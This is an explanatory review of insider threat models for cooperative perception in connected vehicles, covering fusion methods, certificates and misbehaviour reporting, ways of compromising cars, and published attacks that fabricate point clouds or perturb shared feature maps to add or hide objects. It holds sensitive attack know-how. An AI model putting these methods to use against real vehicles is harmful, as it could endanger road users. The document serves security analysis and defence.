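# Insider threat models for cooperative perception in connected vehicles

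## What is cooperative perception, and who counts as an insider?

In cooperative perception, vehicles and sometimes roadside units exchange sensor information by radio so that each can detect objects its own sensors miss. Researchers also call it collaborative or collective perception. Its main purpose is to deal with occlusion. For example, a pedestrian might step into the road in front of a van parked at the kerb. The van hides her from a car coming up behind it, but a car in the opposite lane can see her. Better detection software in the first car would not help, because its sensors receive no signal from where she is standing. Data from the second car would help, provided it is true and arrives in time.

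### What the vehicles send

Most research systems use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A neural network converts the cloud into a feature map, a grid of numbers in which each cell summarises what the network detected at one spot in the scene. The network's last layers convert the feature map into a list of boxes, each with an object class and a confidence score. A vehicle can stop after any of these stages and transmit the result.

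In early fusion, the second car sends its raw points, including the laser returns from the pedestrian. The first car adds them to its own point cloud and runs its detector on the combined scene. In late fusion, the second car runs its own detector and sends a finished box with the label "pedestrian", a position and a confidence score, which the first car merges into its own list. In intermediate fusion, the second car runs the first part of the network and sends the resulting feature map, a grid in which a few cells hold numbers that reflect the pedestrian's presence but that a human could not recognise as a person. The first car combines this grid with its own and runs the remaining layers.

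Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, put all three into one formula:

$$y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X_0), \ldots, f(X_N))$$

Here $V$ is the sensor data of the receiving vehicle, $A$ and the $X$s are the data of the other participants, $f$ is the processing before transmission, $g$ is the processing after it, and $y$ is the resulting list of objects. In early fusion, $f$ does almost nothing and $g$ is the whole detector. In late fusion, $f$ is the whole detector and $g$ only merges boxes.

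*SGCP* (2026), a paper on how connected cars can organise their data exchange, puts late fusion at under 10 megabits per second and early fusion at over 100 for every link between two vehicles. Early fusion also suffers when data arrives late or when the cars misjudge their relative positions, according to the survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) (V2X, "vehicle-to-everything", means radio links between vehicles and their surroundings). With late fusion, however, the sender's mistakes can carry over into the receiver's results.

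If the second car's detector misses the pedestrian, the first car receives no information about her, because the evidence stays in the second car. *PEARL* (2026) adds that false or misaligned boxes from other cars can even increase misdetections.

Intermediate fusion requires the receiver to be able to interpret the sender's feature maps. Feature maps from two unrelated networks have no common meaning, so in the basic scheme, called homogeneous, all participants run the same model. In a heterogeneous system, participants run different models and need a way to translate between them. *PEARL* proposes one such interpreter.

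### OPV2V and the case for intermediate fusion

Researchers nevertheless prefer intermediate fusion, which *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* describes as the mainstream approach. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2021) provided early and influential evidence in *OPV2V*, which introduced an open dataset for perception between vehicles. They generated the data in CARLA, a driving simulator, using eight of its standard towns and a digital copy of Culver City in Los Angeles. OPV2V contains 73 scenes, 11,464 frames and 232,913 labelled vehicle boxes. Each frame has two to seven connected vehicles, about three on average, and each vehicle carries a LiDAR and four cameras.

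The group then compared four LiDAR detectors under early, intermediate and late fusion, and with no sharing at all. Their measure was average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 for detection accuracy. At AP@0.7 a detection counts as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least 70%, where overlap means the area they share divided by the area they cover together. These are the AP@0.7 scores in the standard towns:

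| Detector | No sharing | Late | Early | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 0.406 | 0.578 | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| PointPillar | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| SECOND | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.813 | 0.826 |
| VoxelNet | 0.526 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.864 |

The gain from sharing is large in every row. Intermediate fusion mostly beats early fusion by a small margin, and in the Culver City scenes early fusion came out slightly ahead with PIXOR. *SGCP* ranks early fusion as the most accurate of the three, which seems plausible because raw points contain everything the feature map contains and more. Xu and colleagues attribute their result to the attention mechanism that merges the feature maps, which learns how much weight to give each car's contribution at each location. They proposed this mechanism themselves and compared it with simple baselines for early and late fusion. The table is therefore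 good evidence for sharing, but weaker evidence that feature maps are inherently better than points.

Bandwidth is the stronger argument for intermediate fusion. With VoxelNet, the group compressed the feature maps by a factor of 4,096 and lost only about 3% in accuracy, and intermediate fusion still outperformed the other two approaches. They estimate that a message of that size would take about 5 milliseconds to send, based on a published channel rate of 27 megabits per second rather than a road measurement.

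OPV2V has limits that affect any results obtained on it. Its labelled objects are all vehicles, so the scores do not measure whether a system can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van, which is the standard argument for cooperative perception. The simulated positioning error is 20 millimetres. Security researchers also use the dataset. Zhang and colleagues ran many of their attacks on a version called Adv-OPV2V, and those success rates apply to simulated cars. They also recorded separate data with real vehicles at a test site.

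### What is on the road

Production cars do something much simpler. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* (2025) reports more than two million cars built for Europe with Car2X, its name for direct radio communication between vehicles and with roadside equipment. *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), from the group's software company, CARIAD, gives 2.3 million. Both figures count cars produced, and the user has to activate the function, so far fewer may be taking part.

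These cars exchange warnings, positions and other information over distances of up to 800 metres. The driver sees a symbol for a traffic jam, an accident, roadworks or an approaching emergency vehicle. A roadside unit can also warn of people or animals on the road. This is closer to the pedestrian example, but the car receives a hazard warning, not a feature map for its neural network to process. According to Volkswagen, its optional Travel Assist can also use the warnings to slow the car for the end of a queue that is not yet visible, so remote data can already influence the speed of some production cars.

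The 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), an industry body for carmakers, network operators and technology firms, describes a similar situation. 5GAA (2025) noted that carmakers were sending hazard warnings over mobile networks to a fast-growing number of cars. It also noted that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, planned to assess the sharing of hazard events through a common cloud from 2026. According to 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), members still focus on warnings, and sharing data about moving objects is on the roadmap.

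Vehicles have shared perception data in trials. In March 2026 Aptiv, a car-parts supplier, presented a proof of concept in which one vehicle sends perception data over a 5G network and another uses the data in its own sensor fusion as if it came from an extra sensor. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a real vehicle on a test track sent Collective Perception Messages (CPMs) into a simulated copy of its surroundings. The CPM is the European standard message in which a vehicle or roadside unit reports the objects it has detected, so this test used object sharing, or late fusion.

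None of these companies and researchers describes a production fleet whose cars exchange detected objects or feature maps, though one may exist. The most likely place is China, where 5GAA writes that the safe operation of robotaxis such as those in Shanghai depends on "perception extension" by radio, but the passage gives no detail of what the vehicles exchange. Even so, the attacks on feature-map sharing in the research literature are best read as attacks on systems that carmakers might build.

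### What a signature proves

A car that acts on a message from an unknown sender needs some assurance about where the message came from. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) describes how CPMs provide it. The sender attaches a digital signature to every message, along with a certificate containing the public key that the receiver uses to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the message on the way, and someone without valid credentials cannot produce a signature that passes.

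A valid signature thus establishes that the message came from the holder of an accepted certificate and has not changed since it was signed, but not that its content was true at that moment. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a vehicle can modify the data before the vehicle packs it into a protocol message, which is when the protection begins. Ansari and colleagues call the result "authenticated-but-wrong" data.

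In one of their examples, a car's sensor reaches 100 metres, but the attacker declares a range of 200 metres and reports an object at 190 metres. The signature is valid and the two claims are consistent with each other, so a single receiver that cannot see that location cannot disprove the report.

The sender of an incorrect message may also be honest. If someone blinds a car's sensors from outside, the car signs and sends an incomplete list of objects. Ansari and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour detection system could then classify the blinded car as the attacker.

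Signatures make false messages traceable. Ansari and colleagues rate most of the 16 attacks they identified as low in stealth because every malicious message carries the attacker's certificate, which an authority can revoke if it receives reports. Their assessment is theoretical and assumes that receivers run the checks the paper recommends, most of which need a second honest observer or redundant sensors. But the standards try to suppress duplicate reports of the same object to keep the radio channel free, which removes some of the evidence a check would use.

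### Insiders and outsiders

In cooperative perception, an insider is an attacker who controls an authenticated participant and can send validly signed messages. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2018), in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, define an insider more broadly as an authenticated member of one or more of the networks in and around a connected car, including the wired networks inside the vehicle. Ansari and colleagues, who use the terms "internal" and "external", apply the distinction to the radio network. Their internal attacker is an authenticated member who can communicate with the others, while their external attacker cannot sign messages properly and so has fewer attacks available. An outsider can still listen, because the messages are broadcast.

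Membership and motivation are two of the five attributes in the 2018 model. A malicious attacker wants to harm the network or its members and gains nothing personally, so cost may not deter her. A rational attacker wants a profit, which makes her means and targets easier to predict. Monteuuis and colleagues give the example of a rational attacker who takes the perception algorithms out of a car to sell them to hackers. The person who steals the algorithms may therefore not be the one who uses them against other cars.

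An active attacker generates messages or signals, while a passive attacker only eavesdrops, either on the radio channel or on the wiring inside a car. An insider can also be passive, for instance by joining a group of vehicles and recording what they share.

Ansari and colleagues define an attacker's scope as local if her reach is limited, say to one junction, even if she controls several vehicles. An extended attacker controls entities scattered across the network.

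The remaining attribute is the attacker's goal. A direct attacker attacks the primary target itself, while an indirect attacker reaches it through something else, for example by manipulating a car's sensor to corrupt the CPM that the car sends.

In this scheme, the attacker modeled by Zhang and colleagues is an active insider with a direct goal and, in the basic case, a local scope. She physically controls at least one participating vehicle, including its software and hardware, and can send any data she likes. She cannot break the cryptography, and she does not control every car around the victim, the vehicle whose perception she wants to corrupt. Zhang and colleagues consider it too impractical and expensive for an attacker to control all the surrounding cars on a busy road.

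### What the attacker knows

The five attributes leave out how much the attacker knows about the victim's perception model. This knowledge matters a good deal for intermediate fusion, where vehicles share feature maps, which are grids of numbers. To insert a false car into a feature map, the attacker has to know which numbers the victim's network would interpret as a car, whereas anyone can add a false box to a list of objects.

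A neural network consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and their operations, and weights, which are numbers set by training that determine what the operations compute. For example, a toy detector with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, might compute a confidence score of $3a - 2b$, where the weights are 3 and −2. The gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in each input. Increasing $a$ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, and increasing $b$ by 0.1 subtracts 0.2. Here the gradient is just the list of weights. In a real network it depends on all the weights and on the current input data, but software can still compute it for every input number at once. Training uses gradients to improve the weights, whereas an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and uses gradients to choose the data.

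The change that she adds to the shared data is a perturbation, usually written $\delta$. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker sends $f(A) + \delta$ where an honest participant would send $f(A)$, and the victim computes a different list of objects, $y'$. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that

$$\text{maximises } I(y') \quad \text{subject to } C(\delta)$$

where $I$ measures how far the attack has succeeded, for example whether a given car has vanished from the list, and $C$ stands for the limits on the perturbation. One such limit is that the numbers must stay within the range that real feature maps have, since a receiver could easily reject absurd values.

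A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights of the victim's model and can compute the gradients for this search. A black-box attacker does not know the model's internals. She may be able to run the model and observe its outputs, or she may have only general knowledge of how such detectors behave. Some of the attacks described by Zhang and colleagues require no access to the model, or only the ability to run it.

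Their attack on intermediate fusion is white-box. They briefly justify this by arguing that the attacker has installed the perception model locally to take part, so she has its parameters. In a homogeneous system, it is hard to dispute that she has the model, since a car cannot produce compatible feature maps without a compatible network. The claim that she has its parameters needs more support, because a computer can run a model without letting its owner read the weights.

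## How does an attacker gain control of a participating vehicle, and what can it then see?

The published attacks on cooperative perception assume that the attacker already controls a car. Zhang and colleagues, for example, do not explain how the attacker gained control. The method matters for judging the threat because it affects how many cars the attacker controls, which of their computers she can reach and how long she has before someone stops her.

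### Ways in

A car's owner has the easiest access to it. The car already holds valid credentials, and she can work on it in her garage for as long as she likes without hiding. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who alters her car's feature maps to influence traffic for personal gain. She may not have to break into a computer. If she manipulates a sensor, the unmodified software processes the false input and the car signs the result. But she has only one car, and its credentials can be traced to her.

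With a remote exploit, the attacker uses a software flaw to take over someone else's car. In the best-known case, in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile-network connection. They entered through the infotainment system, the computer behind the screen, radio and navigation. It could not send commands to the car's control network, so they replaced the software on a neighbouring chip that could. They could then interfere with the transmission and, at low speed, with the brakes and steering. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

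Ten years later, researchers from the car-security firm PCAutomotive presented a similar chain of flaws in a 2020 Nissan Leaf. They had to be near the car to enter its infotainment system over Bluetooth, but then kept control through the mobile network. They could track the car, record conversations inside it, operate its doors and mirrors and turn the steering wheel, even while the car was moving.

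Both teams worked on real cars and went through the infotainment system to reach functions that affect driving. Neither sent false messages to other vehicles or attacked a shared perception model. The two cases are therefore good evidence that an outsider can take over a car remotely, but only indirect evidence that the outsider could become an insider in cooperative perception.

The Jeep recall is also relevant to Zhang and colleagues' assumption that controlling every car around the victim would be too expensive. The assumption is convincing if the attacker has to tamper with each car by hand, but less so if she can remotely exploit one flaw that affects every car of a popular model.

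The attacker might also steal a car's credentials and use them in her own transmitter. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a mixed version, in which the attacker computes false data on an outside machine and sends it with the compromised car's radio and credentials. An attacker who has only the credentials still needs believable data to send. A false list of objects is easy to write, but a false feature map requires a neural network compatible with the victim's.

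For cooperative perception, all of these routes remain assumptions. Tao and colleagues list software flaws, supply-chain attacks and malicious insiders as ways to compromise a vehicle, and Wang, Muller and colleagues call the insider a recognised threat to connected vehicles. Both groups start their experiments with the vehicle already compromised.

### Which computer the attacker needs

The infotainment system is the most exposed computer in many cars because it connects to phones and the internet. However, perception messages do not originate there, so an attacker who controls only that system still has to reach others in the car, as Miller and Valasek did.

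The perception computer runs the neural network and produces the feature maps or the list of objects. An attacker who controls this computer can change the data before it reaches the radio unit, which packs it into messages and transmits them.

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research organisations, published security requirements for the radio unit in its *Protection Profile Vehicle C-ITS Station* (2026). Under the profile, the unit relies on a hardware security module, a protected chip that manages keys and signatures and may sit inside the unit or elsewhere in the car. The applications that use the radio may also run elsewhere in the car, and the profile contains no security requirements for them. A radio unit could therefore meet the profile and still sign false data from a compromised perception computer. The consortium wrote the profile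 for early services such as hazard warnings, which it treats as having no relevant safety risk. Cars that brake in response to a received feature map would presumably need stricter rules.

To send a false perception message, the attacker has to change the data before the car signs it and still get it signed. She can do both if she controls the perception computer and the radio unit signs what it receives. She can also do both if she controls the radio unit, by replacing the content just before it is signed, but then she has to compute the feature map somewhere else. She does not have to break into the security module in either case.

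Checks on outgoing messages could hinder an attacker. The European standards body ETSI assumes that each station checks its own messages to avoid sending any that count as misbehaviour, and the consortium's profile offers plausibility and consistency checks as an additional package. Such checks can stop a message that reports an impossible speed, but a slightly altered feature map is much harder to detect because its values stay within the normal range.

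Zhang and colleagues discuss a stronger measure, a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated area of a processor where the perception software could run without other software changing it. They consider it difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side channels, such as timing or power consumption, from which an attacker can infer secrets. It would also do little against an owner who manipulates the sensor.

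### Using a key and copying it

If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few receivers along the road could follow its movements. The European system therefore separates a car's right to participate from the identity it shows on the road.

According to the *EU CCMS Security Policy* from ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport systems, cars use short-lived pseudonym certificates for routine messages. European documents also call these certificates authorization tickets. The car uses a separate long-term certificate, the enrolment credential, to prove to an authority that it is entitled to new pseudonyms.

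The hardware security module stores the private keys that the car uses to sign messages. In the usual design, the car's other computers can send it data and receive a signature, but they cannot read the keys. An attacker who controls the radio unit can therefore get messages signed. Because she cannot copy the keys, she can do this only while she controls the car, and a software update or a workshop visit may end her access.

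Extracting the key is harder because it generally means attacking the protected chip itself. But an attacker who has a copy can sign messages from any transmitter, or from several at once. She can keep doing so after the car is repaired or scrapped, until the certificates expire or receivers stop accepting them.

None of the attacks on shared feature maps requires extracting keys from the car's security module. Even a perfect module would not prevent them, although it would force the attacker to work through the compromised car.

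### One car posing as several

Pseudonyms are meant to keep a receiver from telling whether two of them belong to the same car. As a side effect, if a car holds several that are valid at the same time, an attacker can sign successive messages with different ones and appear to be a small group of cars. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

An insider who can appear as several cars is a particular problem for defences that compare reports from different vehicles. If two honest cars report an empty lane and one insider reports an obstacle, a simple majority vote rejects the obstacle. But if the insider appears as three cars, she wins the vote three to two.

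The security module can limit this by refusing to sign with more than one pseudonym in a given period, as long as the keys stay inside it. The false cars also need plausible positions, and a receiver might notice that all their signals come from the same direction. 5GAA (2022) cites a 2019 conference paper by Trauernicht and Bißmeyer on excluding Sybil attacks.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) tests a defence against an attacker who has compromised $k$ of $n$ vehicles, where $k$ ranges from 1 to $n-1$, and assumes that her budget limits $k$. With a successful Sybil attack, she could get the same number of votes by using multiple identities from a single car, although she would still have only that car's sensors.

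### Reports and revocation

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) specifies how a car can report a suspicious message it receives. The car compiles a report containing the message and the sender's pseudonym certificate, signs and encrypts the report, and sends it to a misbehaviour authority when it has a connection. The authority examines the evidence and may have the sender's certificate revoked.

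ETSI does not treat reporting as a real-time process, and the reporting car does not wait for a decision. Revocation can therefore protect later victims, but the car that received the false message has to rely on its own checks.

Privacy rules slow the investigation further. ETSI requires a report format from which the authority cannot link a car's pseudonyms to its long-term identity, so one car using four pseudonyms may at first look like four cars. Every false message carries a certificate that an authority can revoke, as Ansari and colleagues point out, but an attacker with a stock of pseudonyms can lose one and continue with the next. If the authorities block her long-term credential, she cannot obtain new pseudonyms, but those she already has remain usable until they expire or receivers learn that they are invalid.

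The specification also has gaps in its coverage of cooperative perception. It defines report data for messages about a vehicle's own position and movement and for hazard warnings, and a general format for other applications, but it has no separate section on Collective Perception Messages or feature maps. ETSI adds that the European certificate policy leaves requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release. In the United States, SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineering, issued its own general report format in *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024).

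The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021) describes Secure Cooperative Autonomous systems, a French project that ran from 2017 to 2020. Its researchers tested in-vehicle misbehaviour detection in simulations, in the laboratory and on the road. They tested the central authority's methods only in simulation, which allowed them to generate far more scenarios and reports than a road test could.

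Revocation is also a harsh response to a fault. ETSI counts a car with a broken sensor as misbehaving if it sends false data with valid certificates, whatever the driver's intentions. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) therefore considers software updates alongside certificate control and proposes matching the response to the severity of the misbehaviour.

### What the insider receives

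Once the attacker controls a participant, the other cars send data to her as they would to any other member. In the system described in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each message contains a feature map, a timestamp and the sender's pose, which is its position and orientation. Receivers need the pose and timestamp to align the feature map with their own.

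The attacker receives the victim's feature map rather than its raw sensor data, but the map contains much of what she wants to know. Wang, Muller and colleagues point out that she can run a small object detector on it to estimate which objects the victim perceives. This works only if the victim transmits, and a car that receives data without sharing its own would reveal much less to her.

Some defences give the attacker more information. In a defence proposed by Zhang and colleagues, every car shares an occupancy map, which marks each part of the surroundings as free, occupied or unknown, and the cars compare their maps to find contradictions. Tao and colleagues note that an insider also receives these maps and can use them to look for places that no honest car observes well. If the cars do not exchange occupancy maps, the attacker can derive approximate ones from the feature maps.

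The insider does not see the victim's final list of objects or the software that acts on it. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the attacker access to the perception model but not to the victim's tracking, prediction and planning software. Tracking connects detections over time, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning decides how the car responds. A false car near the lane might make one planner brake and leave another unaffected.

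The attacker can watch from the road to see whether the victim slows down, but this is poor feedback. The victim may have braked for some other reason, and if it didn't brake, the attacker can't tell whether its planner nearly braked or ignored the false car.

### One frame late

The attacker's information about the victim is also out of date. To affect the victim's detections in the current frame, her message has to arrive before the victim combines the data. She does not yet have the victim's feature map for that frame, so she has to use the previous one. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier attack by Tu and colleagues for assuming that all the current frame's data is available.

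At 10 frames per second, a frame lasts 0.1 seconds. A victim travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour, moves

$$15\ \text{m/s} \times 0.1\ \text{s} = 1.5\ \text{m}$$

in that time. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CP-FREEZER*, give 0.4 metres as an example of the width of one cell in a feature map. The shift is then

$$\frac{1.5\ \text{m}}{0.4\ \text{m}} = 3.75\ \text{cells.}$$

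If the attacker used the old map unchanged and the error ran across a parked car, a perturbation aimed at the car would miss by nearly the car's full width, about 1.8 metres. If the error ran along the car's length, most of the perturbation would still fall on the car.

Wang, Song and colleagues correct for this by warping the old feature map, shifting and rotating it to match the change in the victim's pose between the two frames. This removes most of the error for stationary objects but not for moving ones, because it corrects only for the victim's own motion. An oncoming car that also travels at 15 metres per second moves another 1.5 metres between the frames, so it is still almost four cells away from where the warped map places it. An error of one degree in the estimated orientation also shifts an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, or two cells.

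The attacker also needs time to compute. Zhang and colleagues have her prepare the perturbation during the previous frame and adapt it to the next, which gives her up to one LiDAR cycle, or about 100 milliseconds. Zhang, Zhang and Mao assume 10 to 20 frames per second and allow less than 50 milliseconds. Tao and colleagues predict suitable locations two frames ahead. At 10 frames per second and the same speed as above, the victim travels 3 metres in those two frames.

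All of this assumes that messages arrive quickly, and Zhang and colleagues require the transmission delay to be much shorter than a LiDAR cycle. On a congested radio channel, the most recent map might be two or three frames old, and the position errors would grow with each frame of delay.

### Cars the attacker cannot hear

Limited radio range may also keep an insider from receiving some of the messages its victim receives. Suppose the radios reach 300 metres, the insider drives 200 metres behind the victim, and an honest car drives 200 metres ahead of the victim. The victim receives messages from both, but the insider and the honest car are 400 metres apart and do not receive each other's messages. Engineers call this the hidden-terminal problem. Wang, Muller and colleagues note that it can also result from interference, or from the attacker's preference for staying far away.

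The victim combines all the feature maps it receives, so if the hidden, honest car ahead has a clear view of a pedestrian, its data can counteract the insider's attempt to hide her. The insider does not know what the hidden car sends and may not know that it exists, so an attack computed for two participants may fail against three.

According to Wang, Muller and colleagues, earlier attacks on feature maps assumed that the insider receives everything the victim receives. In their own tests on OPV2V, they gave the attacker only the victim's messages and designed an attack that still worked. The attack of Tao and colleagues depends more on messages from the other vehicles, because it uses several past frames to estimate what the whole group can see. If the insider doesn't receive one car's messages, a place that seems unobserved might be in plain view of that car.

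### Running the model and reading it

Zhang and colleagues argue that the insider has the perception model because her car runs it, while her knowledge of the traffic comes from a different source. Zhang, Zhang and Mao apply this argument to systems in which all cars run the same model, so the attacker can examine it by inspecting her own copy.

Tao and colleagues expect manufacturers or service providers to train a model centrally and distribute it to every participating car, because the cars could not otherwise align and decode one another's feature maps. An attacker who compromises one car therefore gains its access to the shared model.

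This inheritance argument requires that the compromised car run the same model as the victim, and that the attacker be able to run that model and read its weights. In a homogeneous system, the cars run the same model by definition. An attacker who controls the perception computer can plausibly run it. Whether she can read the weights depends on how the manufacturer stores and protects them, and work with Tesla and Nvidia hardware is relevant to this question. Wang, Muller and colleagues are more careful than the others, writing only that a compromised vehicle makes knowledge of the model more likely.

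An attacker who can run the model but not read it can test inputs on her own car and observe the results without the victim noticing. She is a black-box attacker with an exact copy of the model but no direct access to its gradients.

Without the model's weights, the attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time, but this would be slow. Zhang, Zhang and Mao put the number of locations in a feature map at about 140,000. Even with only one number per location, and assuming 50 milliseconds per model run, a single estimate would take almost two hours. Testing only the roughly 50 locations that their attack modifies would take 2.5 seconds, or 25 frames. She could use more efficient search methods and do some of the work in advance, but with the weights she can compute the gradient directly. Zhang and colleagues fit one such computation into each LiDAR cycle.

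The argument is also weaker for some participants. A car that sends and receives has both the processing before transmission, $f$, and the processing after it, $g$. A roadside unit that only sends needs only $f$, so an attacker who takes it over might not find $g$. She needs the gradient of $g$ because she adds her perturbation to the output of $f$. In a heterogeneous system, an attacker who takes over a car would find a complete model, but not the victim's.

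### What the main papers assume

The following table compares the attackers in these papers. "Full" means that the attacker knows the architecture and weights of the victim's perception model.

| Paper | Vehicles controlled | Knowledge of the model | Data from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | At least one | Full for intermediate fusion; some other attacks need no access or only the ability to run it | Earlier frames from all participants |
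| Wang, Muller and colleagues | One | Full in the main tests | The victim's previous frame only |
| Wang, Song and colleagues | One | Full | The victim's previous frame |
| Tao and colleagues | At least one | Full | Several past frames from all participants, and occupancy maps if shared |
| Zhang, Zhang and Mao | At least one | Full in homogeneous systems; only the attacker's own model in heterogeneous ones | Messages from earlier frames |
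| Lin and colleagues | One | None; the attacker uses several surrogate models | Feature maps, poses and timestamps |
| Yu and colleagues | From one to all but one | All vehicles run the same model | Feature maps that the vehicles broadcast |

Yu and colleagues stand out in the second column because they propose a defence and want to test it against a strong attacker. They even allow the attacker to corrupt the victim's own feature map, which she can do without taking over the victim's computers, for example by directing false laser signals at its LiDAR.

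Lin and colleagues are the exception in the third column. Their attacker has no access to the victim's weights or detections, so their result does not depend on the inheritance argument. But the attacker needs a collection of surrogate models, and the victim has to accept feature maps in a format those models can produce.

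## What can a compromised vehicle make other vehicles perceive?

An insider may want to make the victim vehicle brake for a car that does not exist, or keep driving because it fails to detect a real one. The insider may also want the victim to perceive a real car slightly out of position, or to delay detection until the result is useless. The difficulty of these attacks depends mainly on what the vehicles share.

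### False boxes and false free space

In late fusion, the attacker only has to add a box for a false car to the list of objects she sends. Zhang and colleagues ran this attack for comparison with their harder attacks, and the false car appeared in the victim's results in 98.7% of cases.

Hiding a real car succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. The attacker can leave the car out of her own list, but she can't cancel entries in other participants' lists, so the victim still adds the car if an honest participant reports it.

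She may, however, be able to change where the victim perceives the car. Several participants often report the same car with slightly different boxes, so the victim applies non-maximum suppression, a filter that keeps the box with the highest confidence score and discards boxes that overlap it too much. The attacker chooses her own scores, so if an honest car reports a parked van with a confidence of 0.8 and she reports it a metre further left with 0.99, the filter keeps her box. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore call such attacks on late fusion trivial.

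A compromised vehicle can also hide an object less directly, by falsely reporting free space. If it only leaves a pedestrian out of its message, the receiver can infer little, because she may have been outside the sender's view. But if it also claims that its sensors cover her location, the omission implies that the location is empty. A receiver that gives weight to such claims might then discount an honest car's report of the pedestrian.

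Ansari and colleagues assessed 16 attacks involving this kind of sharing. They rated most of them low in stealth because an authority can trace the sender, but the victim may still be unable to recognise a false report in time. For example, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second with a sensor range of 100 metres needs six seconds to get close enough to check a stationary object reported 190 metres ahead.

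### Fabricated point clouds

In early fusion, the attacker has to send points that a LiDAR could plausibly have recorded. The sensor emits its laser beams at known angles, and each beam normally returns one point, from the first surface it hits. A receiver could easily reject a false car that has points at impossible angles or doesn't hide the road behind it.

Zhang and colleagues meet these conditions with ray casting, a technique from computer graphics. They place a digital model of a car at the chosen location, calculate where the attacker's real laser beams would cross it, and replace the real returns with the calculated points. The resulting cloud has one point per beam, each at the correct angle. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's perception model to add an object this way.

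The detector responds more strongly when the points are dense and cover more of the car's surface. The attack therefore lets some beams pass through the near side of the false car and return a point from the far side. This makes the false car less realistic, and an existing check for such errors detected 77.7% of the attacks, although an attacker who knows about the check can evade it more often.

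Hiding a car takes a different approach, because the attacker cannot delete the points that other vehicles send. When she only replaced her own points on the car with points on the ground, the attack worked in 5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues instead added the outline of an artificial shape around the real car, so that the detector no longer detects a car in the combined points. They found a suitable shape in advance by running the detector many times, which requires being able to run the model but not to read its weights. The shape alone raised the success rate to 17%, and the complete method, which also chose points better, reached 87.3% in the main test.

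Distance limits both attacks. A car far from the attacker intercepts few of her laser beams, so she has few points to change. Honest cars close to the target make her task harder because they contribute many true points.

### One false feature map among several

In intermediate fusion, the perturbation enters the fusion formula through the attacker's feature map. For frame $i$, the victim computes

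$$y'_i = g(f(V_i),\ f(A_i) + \delta_i,\ f(X_i^0), \ldots, f(X_i^N))$$

The perturbation $\delta_i$ changes only the attacker's map, $f(A_i)$, but the fusion step inside $g$ mixes all the maps before the network detects objects. The perturbation can therefore cancel evidence that the victim's own sensors recorded, which a false entry in a list of boxes cannot do.

When Zhang and colleagues converted fabricated points into a feature map, the maps from honest vehicles outweighed it in most cases. They therefore start from the fabricated points and refine the perturbation using the model's gradients, one step per frame. They change only the cells covering a 5 by 5 metre square around the target.

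The starting point matters because the attacker has little time. Limiting the attacker to one gradient step per frame, instead of unlimited steps, reduced the success rate by 63% for adding objects and 48% for hiding them. Starting from fabricated points then raised the rate by 53% for adding objects and 8% for hiding them.

These are the main simulation results. The last column gives the change in AP away from the target, which measures side effects.

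| Fusion | Attacker's goal | Success | Change in AP elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Add a car | 98.7% | 0 |
| Late | Hide a car | 0.3% | 0 |
| Early | Add a car | 86.0% | −0.4% |
| Early | Hide a car | 87.3% | −0.5% |
| Intermediate | Add a car | 90.0% | −2.0% |
| Intermediate | Hide a car | 99.3% | −3.9% |

The abstract rounds the results for early and intermediate fusion to "over 86%". The introduction mentions 211 traffic scenarios, but the evaluation uses 300 cases for adding objects and 300 for hiding them, so some scenarios presumably provided several cases. Each case lasts ten frames and has three to five connected cars, including the attacker.

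The success criterion for adding a car is lenient, since any overlap between a detected box and the target area counts. The average overlap was 55% in early fusion and 46% in intermediate fusion, so the false cars were often somewhat out of place. That may make little difference to whether a victim vehicle brakes.

The side effects are larger in intermediate fusion because the network's later layers mix neighbouring cells and spread the perturbation. They are still small compared with those of an earlier, untargeted attack by Tu and colleagues, which added about 56 false boxes per frame when Zhang and colleagues reproduced it.

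The attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time when the group randomly dropped 10% of all messages, although success rates fell by 10% to 20%. Changing the detector or the fusion network had little effect, except that objects were hard to hide from FPV-RCNN, a system that also merges proposed boxes at a late stage. This fits the results for late fusion.

The group also added pedestrians and cyclists to the simulation and retrained the models. Pedestrians, whom cooperative perception is especially meant to protect, were easier to hide than other objects because they reflect few laser points and the detector is less confident about them even without an attack.

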